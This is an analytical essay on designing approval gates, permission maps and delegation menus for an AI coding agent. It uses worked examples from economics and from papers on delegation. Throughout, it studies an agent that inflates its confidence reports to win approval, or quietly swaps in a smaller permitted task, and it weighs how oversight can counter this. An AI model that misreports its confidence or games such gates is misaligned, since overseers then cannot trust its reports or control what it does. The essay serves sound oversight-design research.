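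A company that could enforce the map but not truthfulness would still benefit somewhat. The agent would keep the refactoring, raising its autonomy from 65% to 77%, but upgrades and database changes would still go to the engineers.

Binding itself in advance would not solve the agent's problem. Lovén and Tarkoma consider an agent that must choose its whole reporting rule before it sees a task. Its expected payoff is an average over possible tasks, and its report on one task doesn't affect its payoff on another. The best rule for the agent is therefore to give the report with the highest payoff on each task, even when that report is inflated. The coding agent, for example, would choose to bind itself to report 0.8 for every refactoring.

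The paper's closest thing to a training mechanism is a penalty that developers already use when they train language models on human feedback, which lowers a model's reward when it drifts from a reference model. If the reference model is calibrated and stays fixed, a strong enough penalty limits how far the trained model's reports can stray. Lovén and colleagues call this a soft commitment device. It restrains inflation but does not block any particular report. The restraint weakens if developers update the reference model between training rounds, because each round then starts from wherever the last one drifted.

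Honest reporting also requires the agent to have an accurate confidence estimate. The committed policy, unlike the impossibility result, depends on that accuracy because steps 2 and 4 use the estimate directly. If the near-certain figures the small Qwen model stated in the experiment were its actual estimates, it could follow the policy exactly and never hand off a task for lack of confidence.

Lovén and colleagues also propose a remedy that does not need enforced honesty. A separate critic reports the agent's chance of success to the gate. The critic has access to that chance but is rewarded only for accuracy. In their version nobody does the tasks the gate refuses, so the coding company would collect 80% of the reward. The critic must also be accurate near the threshold. If its typical error is σ, the share of binding tasks wrongly approved can grow in proportion to σ, while the calibration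 score worsens only in proportion to σ². Halving the error would then cut the loss of score to a quarter but the wrongly approved tasks only to about half, so a critic can score well and still let through a fair number of unsafe actions.

### Certifying the map in advance

Theorem 35 gives no reason to prefer a narrow map. Removing pairs from Φ either lowers autonomy or leaves it unchanged, while helpfulness and calibration stay at their maximum, so by these measures the best map contains every pair. With an empty map, the agent does no work but still counts as fully helpful and fully calibrated.

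The practical case for a map is an inference from the definitions, not a result in the paper. Whether a pair belongs to Φ depends only on the situation and the action. The company can see both, so it can check membership without knowing how confident the agent is. Suppose the company certifies every pair before including it, perhaps after trials or a review of past work, and then lets the agent perform any certified action, whatever confidence it reports. The certified map then replaces the test against r_min.

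The agent then has no motive to inflate its report, because it gets the same permission for a given action whether it reports 0.6 or 0.9. Lovén and colleagues prove that adding a smooth function of the report to a strictly proper score keeps the score strictly proper only if that function is constant. Here it is constant, so at any weight ratio the agent does best by reporting the true chance. Lovén and Tarkoma call the same remedy domain separation, and point out that a principal who wants to screen on the report cannot use it. With a certified map, the principal can still screen on the situation and the action.

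The drawback is that the company no longer uses what the agent knows about individual tasks. Suppose there are two sorts of upgrade. Routine ones make up 10% of all tasks and have a success chance of 0.95, while troublesome ones make up 5% and have a chance of 0.65. Their average is still 0.85. With a break-even point of 0.8, certifying all upgrades gains the company 0.10 × 0.15 − 0.05 × 0.15, or 0.0075 per task. An honest agent that kept the routine upgrades and handed off the others would gain the company 0.015. The company can recover the difference only by finding a visible sign that separates the two sorts, such as whether the new version is a small patch or a major release.

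*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines a similar boundary, the delegation envelope, as the set of actions that satisfy semantic, evidentiary, procedural and institutional conditions. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it. The paper notes that many real envelopes are probabilistic, because the conditions rest on natural language, retrieved evidence or a model's judgement. A certified map has the same weakness, because a coding agent that decides for itself what counts as a formatting edit can mislabel a job instead of inflating its confidence. The company therefore has to sort tasks by something the agent does not control. Deployed systems enforce such boundaries through software permissions.

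### Substituting a permitted action

Removing the motive to inflate does not give the agent a reason to hand off. If a certified map contains formatting edits, test fixes, upgrades and tidying a single module, but not refactoring across modules, the agent should hand off any such refactoring. It could instead tidy one module, which has a reward of 0.4 and a success chance of 0.9.

The paper does not define what an agent earns for handing off. Assume that it receives a score for its report, as C+ suggests, but no approval reward. With w_C = 1 and w_A = 0.03, the two choices compare as follows:

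| Agent's choice | Approval reward | Expected Brier score | Agent's total | Company's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand off the refactoring | 0 | −0.2275 | −0.2275 | 1.0 |
| Tidy one module | 0.012 | −0.0900 | −0.0780 | 0.4 |

The agent tidies the module. It reports 0.9, which is true, and it does nothing outside the map. If it does this with every refactoring, its autonomy rises from 80% to 92% and its average score improves from −0.097 to −0.080. Helpfulness falls from 1 to 0.928, but a manager who watched only autonomy and calibration would think the agent had improved.

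This problem is familiar in economics. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025) surveys a model in which a principal chooses a set of permitted actions and an agent, who alone observes the state, picks one. The agent's payoff from each action can differ from the principal's. Limiting the set rules out some bad choices but does not make the agent prefer the remaining action that is best for the principal.

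Most of the coding agent's gain comes from the Brier score, not from approval. The score's luck term, −p(1 − p), doesn't affect which report is best for a given action, but it varies between actions, so the agent scores better on those with predictable outcomes. *Designing Markets for Daily Deals* (2013) refers to earlier research on this effect, in which a proper scoring rule can lead an agent to take undesirable actions to make its predictions more accurate. Researchers call a rule principal-aligned if it removes that incentive. *Belief Elicitation from Agents with Competing Incentives* (2023) cites a 2009 result that, with n people making recommendations, such a rule may require the principal to pay up to n times as much as if the recommenders could not influence the outcome.

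The company can't make the agent hand off the refactoring but keep the formatting edits by giving it a fixed bonus for each hand-off. The bonus would have to exceed 0.1495, the difference between the two totals, for the agent to give up the refactoring. But the agent gets only 0.03 more by doing a formatting edit than by handing it off, so any bonus above 0.03 would make it hand off formatting edits as well. The company also can't cancel the luck term by adding r(1 − r), where r is the agent's report, because this amount varies with the report and would make 0.575 the best report for a refactoring instead of 0.65.

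Giving accuracy less weight works better, and the company can do this under a certified map because any positive weight on accuracy keeps the reports honest. At w_C = 0.1 and w_A = 0.03, the agent gains only 0.02575 more from tidying the module than from handing off, and a bonus between 0.02575 and 0.03 gives the right behaviour on both refactoring and formatting. The agent would still hand off genuine small jobs whose approval is worth less to it than the bonus. Under a confidence gate with a threshold of 0.8, the resulting w_A/w_C ratio of 0.3 would have led the agent to inflate its reports on every binding task in the example.

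The incentive reverses if the company does not score tasks that the agent hands off. A Brier score is never above zero, so the agent may do better by handing off a task and receiving zero. At the original weights, it would keep a task only if the approval reward of 0.03 exceeded p(1 − p). This is true of formatting edits, at 0.0196, but not of test fixes, at 0.09, or upgrades, at 0.1275, so the agent would keep only 40% of the work. Whether it hands off too little or too much therefore depends on the reward for handed-off tasks, which Theorem 35 does not need to specify.

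### Mistakes in drawing the map

A company can include a pair that falls short of its standard or exclude one that meets it. In Theorem 35, wrongly including database changes does no harm, because an honest agent sees that its chance is only 0.55 and hands them off. A certified map has no such second check, so the agent goes ahead. Under both arrangements, a wrong exclusion leaves the engineers doing work that the agent could have done.

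Lovén and Tarkoma measure the cost of a wrong decision by the distance between the true chance and the break-even point, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. With a break-even point of 0.8 and a difference of 1, the possible mistakes cost the coding company these amounts, averaged over all its tasks:

| Mistake | Calculation | Loss per task |
|---|---|---|
| Including database changes | 0.08 × 0.25 | 0.0200 |
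| Including refactoring | 0.12 × 0.15 | 0.0180 |
| Excluding dependency upgrades | 0.15 × 0.05 | 0.0075 |
| Excluding test fixes | 0.25 × 0.10 | 0.0250 |
| Excluding formatting edits | 0.40 × 0.18 | 0.0720 |

On these figures, keeping the agent away from formatting edits loses more than three times as much value as letting it change the production database. Few managers would agree, because the calculation treats all failures as equally bad. If a failed database change means a loss of 10, while a success is still worth 1 and a hand-off 0.8, the break-even chance of success for these changes rises to 0.98. Wrongly letting the agent make them then loses 0.38 per task on average, far more than any other mistake in the table.

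The model of Lovén and colleagues applies the same threshold, r_min, to every task, so the threshold cannot account for this difference. The map can account for it by never assigning database changes to the agent, however confident the agent is. In the graded version in *Toward a Science of Intent*, more severe actions require higher confidence that all four conditions hold.

Wrong inclusions are also easier to discover than wrong exclusions. The company will soon notice if the agent fails at 45% of its database changes. But if the company wrongly excludes upgrades, the agent never performs one, so the company gets no evidence that it could.

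The company could use the agent's reports on the tasks it hands off to revise the map. A steady 0.85 on upgrades, for example, would suggest that they belong in it. But if the company extends the map based on these reports, the agent can gain permission later by reporting higher numbers now, so it again has a motive to inflate them. This is a problem for anyone who, like Baum and colleagues, expects to revise the rules after each round of work. Trials are a better basis for revision. The agent attempts a sample of upgrades on a copy of the software, and the company counts how many work.

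## Approval rules that need no enforcement

A committed policy works only if something keeps the agent from misreporting. The alternative is to let the agent report whatever best serves its objective and design the approval rule around those reports. This requires commitment only from the company, which must still follow its own rule.

### Raising the threshold

With a threshold of 0.8, the coding agent inflated its reports on refactoring because the threshold was close enough to be worth reaching. The company can move it further away. Under the Brier score, inflation pays only if the threshold lies within √(w_A R / w_C) of the true chance of success, which at a ratio of 0.03 is about 0.173. Lovén and colleagues put the threshold exactly that far above the principal's break-even point, p_min. On a task right at break-even, the cost of reaching the threshold then equals the value of approval:

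w_C (r_0 − p_min)² = w_A R

r_0 = p_min + √(w_A R / w_C)

Lovén and Tarkoma call r_0 the reserve. For the coding company it is 0.8 + 0.173, or about 0.973. On any task below break-even, exaggerating enough to get approval isn't worth it for the agent, so it reports honestly and the gate rejects the task. Exaggerating is worthwhile for the agent on any task above break-even.

| Kind of task | Share | True chance | Cost of reporting 0.973 | Best report | Gate |
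|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting edits | 40% | 0.98 | not needed | 0.98 | approves |
| Test fixes | 25% | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.973 | approves |
| Dependency upgrades | 15% | 0.85 | 0.015 | 0.973 | approves |
| Refactoring across modules | 12% | 0.65 | 0.104 | 0.65 | refuses |
| Production database changes | 8% | 0.55 | 0.179 | 0.55 | refuses |

The gate approves exactly the 80% of tasks that meet the company's standard, as it would if the company could see the agent's beliefs. The company gains 0.1045 per task over handing everything off, compared with 0.0865 when it leaves the threshold at 0.8 and the agent inflates its reports. If refused tasks go to an engineer, the division of work is the same as under a committed policy whose map contains every pair.

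The reports are less accurate at the higher threshold. The agent overstates its chances on 40% of tasks, at an average Brier loss of about 0.0036 per task, compared with 0.0027 at the lower threshold. Anyone who chose between the two gates by calibration would pick the wrong one. From a report of exactly 0.973, the company can infer only that the true chance lies between 0.8 and 0.973, so it cannot distinguish test fixes from upgrades. Reports above or below that figure are honest, so the engineers at least receive accurate numbers with the tasks the gate refuses.

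The design also depends on the agent inflating its reports. With a threshold of 0.973, an honest agent would get only its formatting edits through. Its autonomy would be 40% and the company's gain would be 0.072, compared with 0.1045 for the same agent with a threshold of 0.8. An honest agent is a real possibility because, as the earlier discussion of training noted, a method that moves in small steps may never find the inflated report. A company should therefore look for signs of inflation before raising its threshold to offset it.

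It also needs a fair estimate of the ratio w_A/w_C, because real tasks have chances throughout the range from 0.65 to 0.85. None of the five kinds of task has a chance in that range, so any threshold from about 0.824 to 1 would sort them correctly. But if the true ratio were 0.02 instead of 0.03, a threshold of 0.973 would turn away every real task with a chance between 0.8 and 0.832.

Finally, the company has to keep its commitment, which is harder when the reports it must refuse look good. If it approves test fixes reported at 0.9, then 0.9 becomes the real threshold, and at a ratio of 0.03 any task with a chance of success above 0.727 can meet it.

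### Other scoring rules

The square-root formula belongs to the Brier score. Every strictly proper score can be built from a strictly convex function G, and the expected loss from reporting r when the true chance is p is

D_G(p, r) = G(p) − G(r) − G′(r)(p − r)

With G(p) = p², D_G(p, r) is (r − p)². Lovén and Tarkoma define the reserve in general as the report above break-even at which D_G(p_min, r_0) equals w_A R / w_C. They prove that approving every report at or above the reserve sorts tasks correctly under every strictly proper score, provided such a report exists. Applying the Brier formula to a different score can give the wrong reserve. In one example with a break-even point of 0.4, the correct reserve is 0.622 but the Brier formula gives 0.7, so the gate refuses tasks it should approve.

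The threshold does not depend on the mix of tasks, so the coding company could take on twice as many refactorings next year without changing it. In auction theory, by contrast, the best reserve price depends on how bidders' valuations are distributed, so a seller who misjudges the distribution sets the wrong price.

The logarithmic score, an alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what actually happened. At a ratio of 0.03, the coding company's reserve under this score is about 0.885. Honest reports on test fixes clear that reserve, and only reports on upgrades need inflating. Part of the improvement comes from the logarithmic score penalizing the same misstatement more heavily, and a developer could get a similar effect by giving the Brier score more weight. But no reweighting of the Brier score can reproduce the logarithmic score's infinite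 expected penalty for claiming certainty when failure is possible.

### How steep the rule must be

A threshold at 0.973 treats 0.972 and 0.973 as if they were worlds apart, which few real approval processes could defend. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that a gradual rule can do the same job. It must approve with certainty from the reserve upwards. Below the reserve, the chance of approval that a report brings must never be worth more to the agent than a break-even task would lose by making that report. The most generous rule that qualifies is a ramp, which for the coding company is

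q(r) = (r − 0.8)² / 0.03, for r between 0.8 and 0.973

Under this rule, a report of 0.9 has a one-in-three chance of approval. For an upgrade, that report gains an expected 0.01 from approval and loses 0.0025 in accuracy, a net gain of 0.0075. Reporting 0.973 gains 0.03 and loses 0.0152, a net gain of 0.0148, so the agent reports 0.973. For a refactoring, reporting 0.9 loses 0.0625 in accuracy for the same 0.01 gain, so the agent reports honestly. In the end, approval is not left to chance for any of the five kinds of task.

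The ramp also suits an agent that learns in small steps, because it provides a slope to follow, which a cliff does not. As the report on a task with true chance p rises along the ramp, the payoff changes at the constant rate 2w_C(p − 0.8). This rate is positive for tasks above break-even and negative for tasks below it, so small steps raise the reports on test fixes and upgrades to the reserve and leave those on refactorings where they are.

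A straight line also works if it is steep enough. Just below the reserve, raising the report further increases the expected penalty on a break-even task by 2 × 0.173, or 0.346, per unit of report. Certain approval is worth 0.03, so the approval probability must climb at a rate of at least 0.346 / 0.03, about 11.5, to make the last step worthwhile. Lovén and Tarkoma call this the critical slope and show that no correct rule can be less steep. Under the Brier score it equals 2 / √(w_A R / w_C). A line with that slope rises from zero at a report of 0.887 to certainty at 0.973. A rule that levels off smoothly at the top can come arbitrarily close to perfect sorting but never reach it, because it flattens just below the reserve, where the slope is needed.

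A rule slightly below the critical slope loses very little. When the rule is too shallow, the agent stops below the reserve on tasks just above break-even and settles for a less than certain approval. Few tasks fall in this band, each loses only a little approval probability, and a wrong decision so close to break-even does little harm. The width of the band, the lost probability and the harm each shrink in proportion to the shortfall, so the total loss shrinks with its cube. If chances of success were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coding company would gain 0.02 per task from perfect sorting. By Lovén and Tarkoma's formula for the Brier score, a well-chosen rule 10% below the critical slope would lose about 0.00001 of that, and one 20% below about 0.00009. Lovén and Tarkoma claim this result only for small shortfalls.

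### When approval is worth too much

A report cannot exceed 1, so the Brier reserve exists only if w_A R / w_C is at most (1 − p_min)². For the coding company this limit is 0.04, not far above the assumed ratio of 0.03. Above the limit, in what the two papers call the saturated regime, the agent can profit by claiming certainty on some tasks below break-even, and no threshold excludes these tasks while passing every good one. At the ratio of 0.3 that proved useful under a certified map, the agent could profit by reporting 1 even for a database change, so the gate would pass everything.

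The limit is lower when a failure does more harm. With the earlier loss of 10 for a failed database change, the break-even chance of success is about 0.982 and the limit falls to about 0.0003. The coding agent's ratio is about ninety times that limit, so even a threshold of 1 would let through any database change with a chance of success above 0.827.

The logarithmic score has no such limit, because it penalizes false certainty infinitely. At a ratio of 0.03, it sets the reserve for these database changes at about 0.9986. The mathematics is sound, but the safety of the company's database would depend on the agent's ability to distinguish a 0.98 chance from a 0.99 chance, and on the company's ability to estimate the ratio.

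Under the Brier score, Lovén and Tarkoma offer partial approval instead. The gate approves only reports of exactly 1, and only with probability

λ = w_C (1 − p_min)² / (w_A R)

This reduces the benefit of claiming certainty until there is none for a break-even task. They prove that the rule is the best among those that reject almost every task below break-even, but do not settle whether a rule that lets some bad tasks through could do better. For the coding company at a ratio of 0.3, approving everything does better, gaining 0.0665 per task compared with 0.0139 under the rule. λ is 0.133 in this case, so the rule rejects every refactoring and database change but also 87% of formatting edits.

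A second difficulty arises when rewards differ between tasks, because a larger reward makes a longer stretch worthwhile. Suppose refactorings have a chance of 0.75 and the full reward of 1, while upgrades keep their chance of 0.85 but carry a reward of only 0.1. The threshold must then exceed 0.923 to keep refactorings out, but be no higher than 0.905 to let upgrades in. Lovén and colleagues acknowledge that in such cases there may be no single threshold that sorts correctly.

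A company that can tell what kind of task it has could set a separate threshold for each kind, in this example 0.973 for refactorings and 0.855 for upgrades. This goes beyond the model, which applies one threshold to all tasks. It also brings back a familiar weakness, because separate thresholds work only if the agent cannot choose how a task is labelled.

Raising the threshold also doesn't stop the agent from substituting a smaller job for a refactoring, because the agent loses only about 0.005 by reporting 0.973 for tidying one module and gains 0.012 from the approval.

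### Charging for approval

The company could avoid inflated reports by making approval worthless to the agent. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that, when the principal can set payments freely, every arrangement that makes honesty the agent's best policy is a proper score minus a charge equal to the value of approval to the agent. The coding agent would pay 0.03 each time the gate approved a task with a reward of 1. It would then gain nothing from approval, so the company could return the threshold to 0.8 and still receive honest reports. This works at any ratio, including those beyond the saturation limit.

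They argue that the charge can't be applied in practice, because an agent has no budget and somebody else fixed its rewards during training. This is a fair objection for a company that buys its coding agent, but a developer can apply the charge during training by subtracting the approval reward or never adding it. If the pull towards approval comes from an explicit term in the objective, removing it is easy. If it comes from raters who prefer finished work to a request for permission, the developer would first have to measure how strong it is.

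Lovén and Tarkoma conclude that below the saturation limit, the charge makes reports more honest but does not improve decisions, because the raised threshold already sorts perfectly there.

### A separate critic

A developer can keep the approval reward but withhold it from the component that produces the report. The separate critic described in the previous section serves this purpose. It supplies the number to the gate and is rewarded only for accuracy. Lovén and colleagues call this design "role separation" because a different component, the actor, chooses the action.

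The proposition assumes a yes-or-no gate, an actor that always picks the most rewarding action, and a critic that knows that action's true chance of success. Under these assumptions, the three measures are the same as for an honest agent behind an ordinary gate, with autonomy at 80% for the coding company and the vetoed tasks left undone. Dropping those tasks is a modelling choice. If the company sent them to its engineers instead, it would get the results of a committed policy with a full map, without having to enforce honesty.

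The rule assumes that the critic has the same information as the actor, which is demanding. An outside model that reads only the task description will lack some of that information. If it could not tell routine upgrades from troublesome ones, it would honestly report their average of 0.85 and the gate would approve both. Giving the critic access to the actor's internal states might solve this, but the developer must then make sure that the approval reward does not shape the critic through anything it shares with the actor.

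Even an informed critic will make errors. Suppose its reports are normally distributed around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.1. At a threshold of 0.8, the gate wrongly approves about 7% of refactorings and 0.6% of database changes, and wrongly vetoes 31% of upgrades and 16% of test fixes. With engineers doing the vetoed work, the company gains about 0.094 per task, which is more than the 0.0865 it gets from a self-interested agent at the same threshold but less than the 0.1045 from perfect sorting. The raised threshold reached 0.1045 only because the agent knew its own chances exactly, and an agent that knew them less precisely would make similar mistakes.

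The actor's choice also depends on how it is rewarded in training. If its reward is the value of the action it selects, whether or not the gate approves, it will choose the refactoring, as the proposition requires. If it is rewarded only when the gate approves, it will tidy one module instead.

### Randomised approval

Researchers studying decision markets had already encountered a related problem. In a decision market, participants forecast what would happen under each available action, and the organiser uses the forecasts to choose one. Only the forecasts for the chosen action can be scored, because nobody learns what the others would have led to. A forecaster can exploit this by steering the choice towards an action with a high expected score. According to Lovén and colleagues' summary of the literature, Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no combination of a scoring rule and a decision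 rule of the usual kind is strictly proper, and Chen and colleagues showed in 2014 that randomising the choice of action restores the incentive to forecast honestly.

To fix this, the organiser commits to giving every action some chance of selection, however poor its forecast, and divides each score by the probability of choosing that action. Suppose the organiser chooses the action with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other action 5% of the time. Scores for the first are divided by 0.95, and scores for the second are divided by 0.05, which multiplies them by 20. Each forecast then has the same average weight, whatever the probabilities are. Steering the choice no longer changes what forecasters can expect to earn, so they again do best by forecasting honestly.

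In the model of Lovén and colleagues, the coding agent receives a score on every task, approved or not, so it has no missing scores to correct. The value of approval itself distorts its reports. Suppose the company approves 95% of reports at or above 0.8 and 5% of those below. Clearing the threshold then raises the chance of approval by 0.90. Since approval is worth 0.03 to the agent, it gains 0.027, which is still more than the 0.0225 it loses by inflating its report on a refactoring. The rule also approves one honestly reported database change in twenty. The company could narrow the gap between the two probabilities, but the agent would keep inflating reports on tasks just short of the threshold until the gap vanished and approval no longer depended on the reports.

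Applying the market organiser's correction here would mean dividing the approval reward by the probability of approval, so that a low report that happened to be approved would earn twenty times as much. A market organiser can make this correction because it pays the scores. Lovén and colleagues point out that the agent's stake in approval does not come from the principal, so the principal has nothing to rescale. A developer who controls that reward in training could rescale it, but removing it would be simpler and would spare the company the random approvals.

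### When commitment is still worth having

A principal who only wants the right tasks approved has little reason to enforce honesty. Lovén and Tarkoma reason that the benefit of outside regulation of such agents cannot exceed the harm from wrongly approved tasks. For the coding company, that harm is 0.038 per task if the gate passes everything, 0.018 if the threshold stays at 0.8, and zero at the correct reserve. A company that can estimate the ratio w_A/w_C and stay below the saturation limit should spend its money on that estimate rather than on a verifier.

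This changes when someone else uses the numbers. A release manager who believed the reports of 0.973 would plan for 2.7% of test fixes and upgrades to fail, when almost 12% do. Keeping records would correct that average but would not show which upgrades are more likely to fail, because every report in the group is the same. Lovén and Tarkoma note that no correction can recover the true figures, and that averaging the reports of many agents does not help if they all inflate in the same direction. A developer can fix this by removing the approval reward or adding a well-informed critic. A company that buys its agent can make neither change to that agent, so it would benefit from an enforced duty of truthfulness, if anyone could supply one.

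When the stakes are high, the company should instead use the feasibility map to rule out database changes, where the raised threshold fails, and apply that threshold to everything else. The company needs honesty that the gate cannot induce only when an action is sometimes dangerous and sometimes safe, and the agent alone can tell which.

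## Delegation sets in economics

A raised threshold and a certified map both limit an agent whose rewards the company cannot change. Economists have studied this situation, now called the delegation problem, since Holmström posed it in the late 1970s. A principal has to choose an action but lacks the information to choose well. An agent has the information but wants something slightly different, and the principal can't use payments to influence the agent's choice. In Holmström's analysis, published in 1984, the principal decides in advance on a set of permitted actions, called the delegation set, and lets the agent choose among them.

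Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) explain in *Simple Delegated Choice* that any rule for turning an agent's reports into actions without randomising is equivalent to a menu of actions. The agent would work out which report leads to the action it likes best and send that one, so the principal may as well list the actions and let the agent pick, instead of asking for its information.

### The best cap

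Suppose the coding company has to reserve servers for each job. A job needs a share θ of 100 servers, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the agent can tell what a job needs, but it prefers to reserve a larger share, θ + b, perhaps because its training rewarded quick results. If it reserves a share a, the company loses (a − θ)² and the agent loses (a − θ − b)².

The agent always errs upwards, so the company considers a cap, c. There are two cases:

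- If θ is at most c − b, the agent reserves its preferred amount, θ + b, and the company loses b².
- If θ is above c − b, the agent stops at the cap and the company loses (c − θ)².

The first case covers a share c − b of all jobs. The expected loss is therefore

L(c) = (c − b)b² + ∫ (c − θ)² dθ, with θ running from c − b to 1

= (c − b)b² + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

As the cap rises, this loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². The rate is negative while c is below 1 − b and positive above it, so the best cap is 1 − b. Substituting it gives

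L = (1 − 2b)b² + (2/3)b³ = b² − (4/3)b³

The formula holds for b up to 1/2. With a larger bias, the company does best to reserve 50 servers for every job.

For b = 0.2, the cap is 80 servers and the expected loss is about 0.029. The agent reserves exactly what it wants on jobs that need up to 60 servers, which are 60% of all jobs. On the rest it reserves 80, which is also the average need of those jobs. A cap is right when it equals the average need of the jobs it limits, because the company would choose the same number if it knew only that a job belonged to that group.

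The autonomy measure A would be 1 here, since the agent handles every job itself. The 60% instead measures how often the cap leaves the agent's choice unchanged. The cap is easy to enforce because software only has to check the size of each reservation.

### What commitment adds

If the company commits to nothing, the agent sends a message about the job and the company then reserves whatever it thinks best. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this arrangement in 1982. Economists call it cheap talk because the messages bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

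If the company believed precise messages, the agent would overstate every need by 0.2, so only vague messages can be credible. Suppose the agent reports "low" when the need is below some border x and "high" when it is above. The company responds with the average need in each group, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. At the border the agent must be indifferent between the two responses, so its preferred amount, x + 0.2, must lie halfway between them, which gives x = 0.1. The company reserves 5 servers after "low" and 55 after "high", and its expected loss is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. Three credible messages would require a bias below 1/12.

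| Arrangement | Loss at b = 0.2 | Loss at b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 1 − b | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Full discretion | 0.040 | 0.090 |
| Best cheap-talk equilibrium | 0.061 | 0.083 |
| No delegation, 50 servers for every job | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.2, the company would do better to give the agent complete freedom than to hear its advice and make the decision itself. At 0.3, cheap talk conveys no information and complete freedom is worse than a fixed reservation. A cap of 70 still removes about a third of the loss at that bias.

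The company will be tempted to break its commitment when a request is below the cap. If the agent reserves 50 servers, for example, the company can infer that the job needs 30 and cut the reservation. If it does so regularly, the agent will learn to ask for more, and the arrangement becomes cheap talk. To keep its commitment, the company has to approve requests that it knows are too high, whereas under a raised approval threshold it had to refuse reports that looked good.

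### When a single interval is best

A cap permits every amount below it, but the company could also ban a range in the middle, for instance by allowing reservations of up to 40 servers or of 60 to 80. Economists including Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano (1991) and Ricardo Alonso and Niko Matouschek (2008) worked out when such gaps help.

When needs are evenly spread, gaps in the permitted amounts don't help the company. An agent whose preferred amount falls inside a gap of width w chooses the nearer edge. Half of these agents move down, which the company likes, and half move up, which it dislikes. The average loss on the affected jobs rises from b² to b² + w²/12, because loss is the square of the error, so an increase in error adds more loss than an equal decrease removes. A gap from 40 to 60 would raise the average loss from 0.040 to about 0.043.

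If smaller needs are much more common than larger ones, however, most of the affected jobs are in the lower half of the gap, so most reservations move down. By the same calculation, the company gains from a narrow gap where the density of needs falls at a proportional rate above 1/b. At a bias of 0.2, the density would have to drop by more than 63% over a range of 20 servers.

If the density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is straight or curves downwards, it can fall this steeply only at the top of the range. The cap already applies there, so the steep fall gives no reason to add a gap. The uniform and normal distributions are both log-concave. A gap can also help when the agent's bias varies. If the agent reserves roughly the same amount for every job, banning middle amounts forces it to distinguish small jobs from large ones.

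Augias and Uhe (2025) add in *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* that the principal should permit more when the agent has better alternatives outside the menu, provided the density is log-concave and the bias is constant. An AI agent can't leave for another employer, but handing a job to the engineers may be a similar alternative. If training makes hand-offs attractive, the agent will hand off more jobs when the menu is tight, and the company may do better to loosen it.

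Permissions for software agents are usually lists of separate actions, for which caps and intervals have no direct meaning. Khodabakhsh and colleagues study this case with a model in which each action has a value that only the agent sees, plus a known bias that makes the agent like it more or less than the principal does. Finding the best menu of permitted actions is computationally hard in general. But when the values are independent, a simple threshold menu, which permits every action whose bias is below some limit, achieves at least a third of what the best menu would.

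A guarantee of a third of the best menu's value may still leave the principal with very little. In one of the paper's examples, each of n actions has a one-in-n chance of being worth almost 1 and is otherwise worthless. The agent's biases are so strong that it always picks the last permitted action on the list. With ten actions, any menu gives the principal about 0.1 on average, whereas a principal who saw the values would get about 0.65. The guarantee also no longer holds if the agent has an alternative of uncertain value that the principal cannot forbid. For a coding agent, this could be a command that the permission system does not cover.

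### Menus that depend on the context

Unlike Holmström's delegation set, a feasibility map depends on a context the principal can observe, so it is in effect a separate menu for each context. If the company in the server example can see whether a job needs more or less than 50 servers, it can cap small jobs at 30 and large jobs at 80, which reduces its expected loss from 0.029 to 0.019. The agent also has less discretion, reserving the number of servers it wants on 20% of jobs instead of 60%, because the company relies less on the agent's knowledge when it can observe more itself.

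The two agents also have different motives. Holmström's agent cares only about which action is taken, and the menu makes its reports unnecessary. Lovén and colleagues' agent also earns a score for accuracy, which can influence the action it chooses.

A committed policy also has a delegate. In the server problem, a job that needs all 100 servers gets 80, and the company bears the loss. If an engineer reviewed the jobs that hit the cap, the company could avoid part of that loss, but the review would take some of the engineer's time.

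### Delegation without known odds

The cap of 80 servers assumes that the company knows how needs are distributed, but a company that puts an agent on an unfamiliar kind of work may not know this. In September 2026, two groups of economists independently dropped the assumption, one of them in *Prior-Free Delegation* (McGovern, Napp and Zheng, 2026). The groups then combined their work on a constant bias in *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). They judge each rule by its expected loss in the worst state.

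Among menus fixed in advance, no rule has a worst-case loss below the smaller of b² and 1/4. At a bias of 0.2 this bound is 0.04, and both full discretion and the cap of 80 achieve it. The cap loses 0.04 on small jobs and on a job that needs all 100 servers. Uncertainty about the distribution therefore gives the company no reason to remove its cap.

The principal can reduce its worst-case loss by choosing the menu at random. He and colleagues illustrate this with a bias of 1/2, where any fixed menu has a worst-case loss of at least 0.25. With probability 1/3 the principal fixes the action at 1/4, and with probability 2/3 it lets the agent choose anything from 1/2 to 1. The fixed action does badly in high states and the range does badly in low ones, so mixing them lowers the worst-case loss to 0.1875.

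The best random rule has a default that is always available, a gap just above it that is always closed, and beyond the gap a range whose ends are random. The principal can run it as an application process:

1. It draws a floor for the range at random and announces it.
2. The agent either accepts the default or applies for more.
3. A lottery decides the application. If it fails, the agent gets the default. If it succeeds, the agent picks any amount between the floor and a random ceiling.

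A failed application leaves the agent no worse off than the default, so it applies exactly when it prefers the range to the default. Randomness replaces a price in this design. Both sides dislike unpredictable outcomes, and larger requests make outcomes less predictable, so the agent has less to gain by asking for too much.

The default is

a₀ = b(1 − ½e^(1 − 1/b))

and the worst-case loss is a₀². At a bias of 1/2 this is about 0.166, a third below the best fixed menu. At 0.2 it is 0.0393 compared with 0.04, and the closed gap runs from 19.8 to 20.2 servers, which is less than one server wide.

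The random rule also does worse than the plain cap if needs turn out to be evenly spread. At a bias of 0.2, the paper's formulas give a loss of about 0.038 per job under the random rule and 0.029 under the cap. With the random rule, the company would give up 0.009 in a quite ordinary case to save 0.0007 in the worst one, so it should keep the cap. The random rule makes more sense when the bias is large and the company has good reason to fear the bad states.

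The same rule remains optimal if the principal knows only an upper limit on the agent's bias, even if the bias varies with the state in unknown ways. This matters for AI agents because nobody knows their biases exactly. The company would need to estimate the most its agent might overreach, but not how much it usually does.

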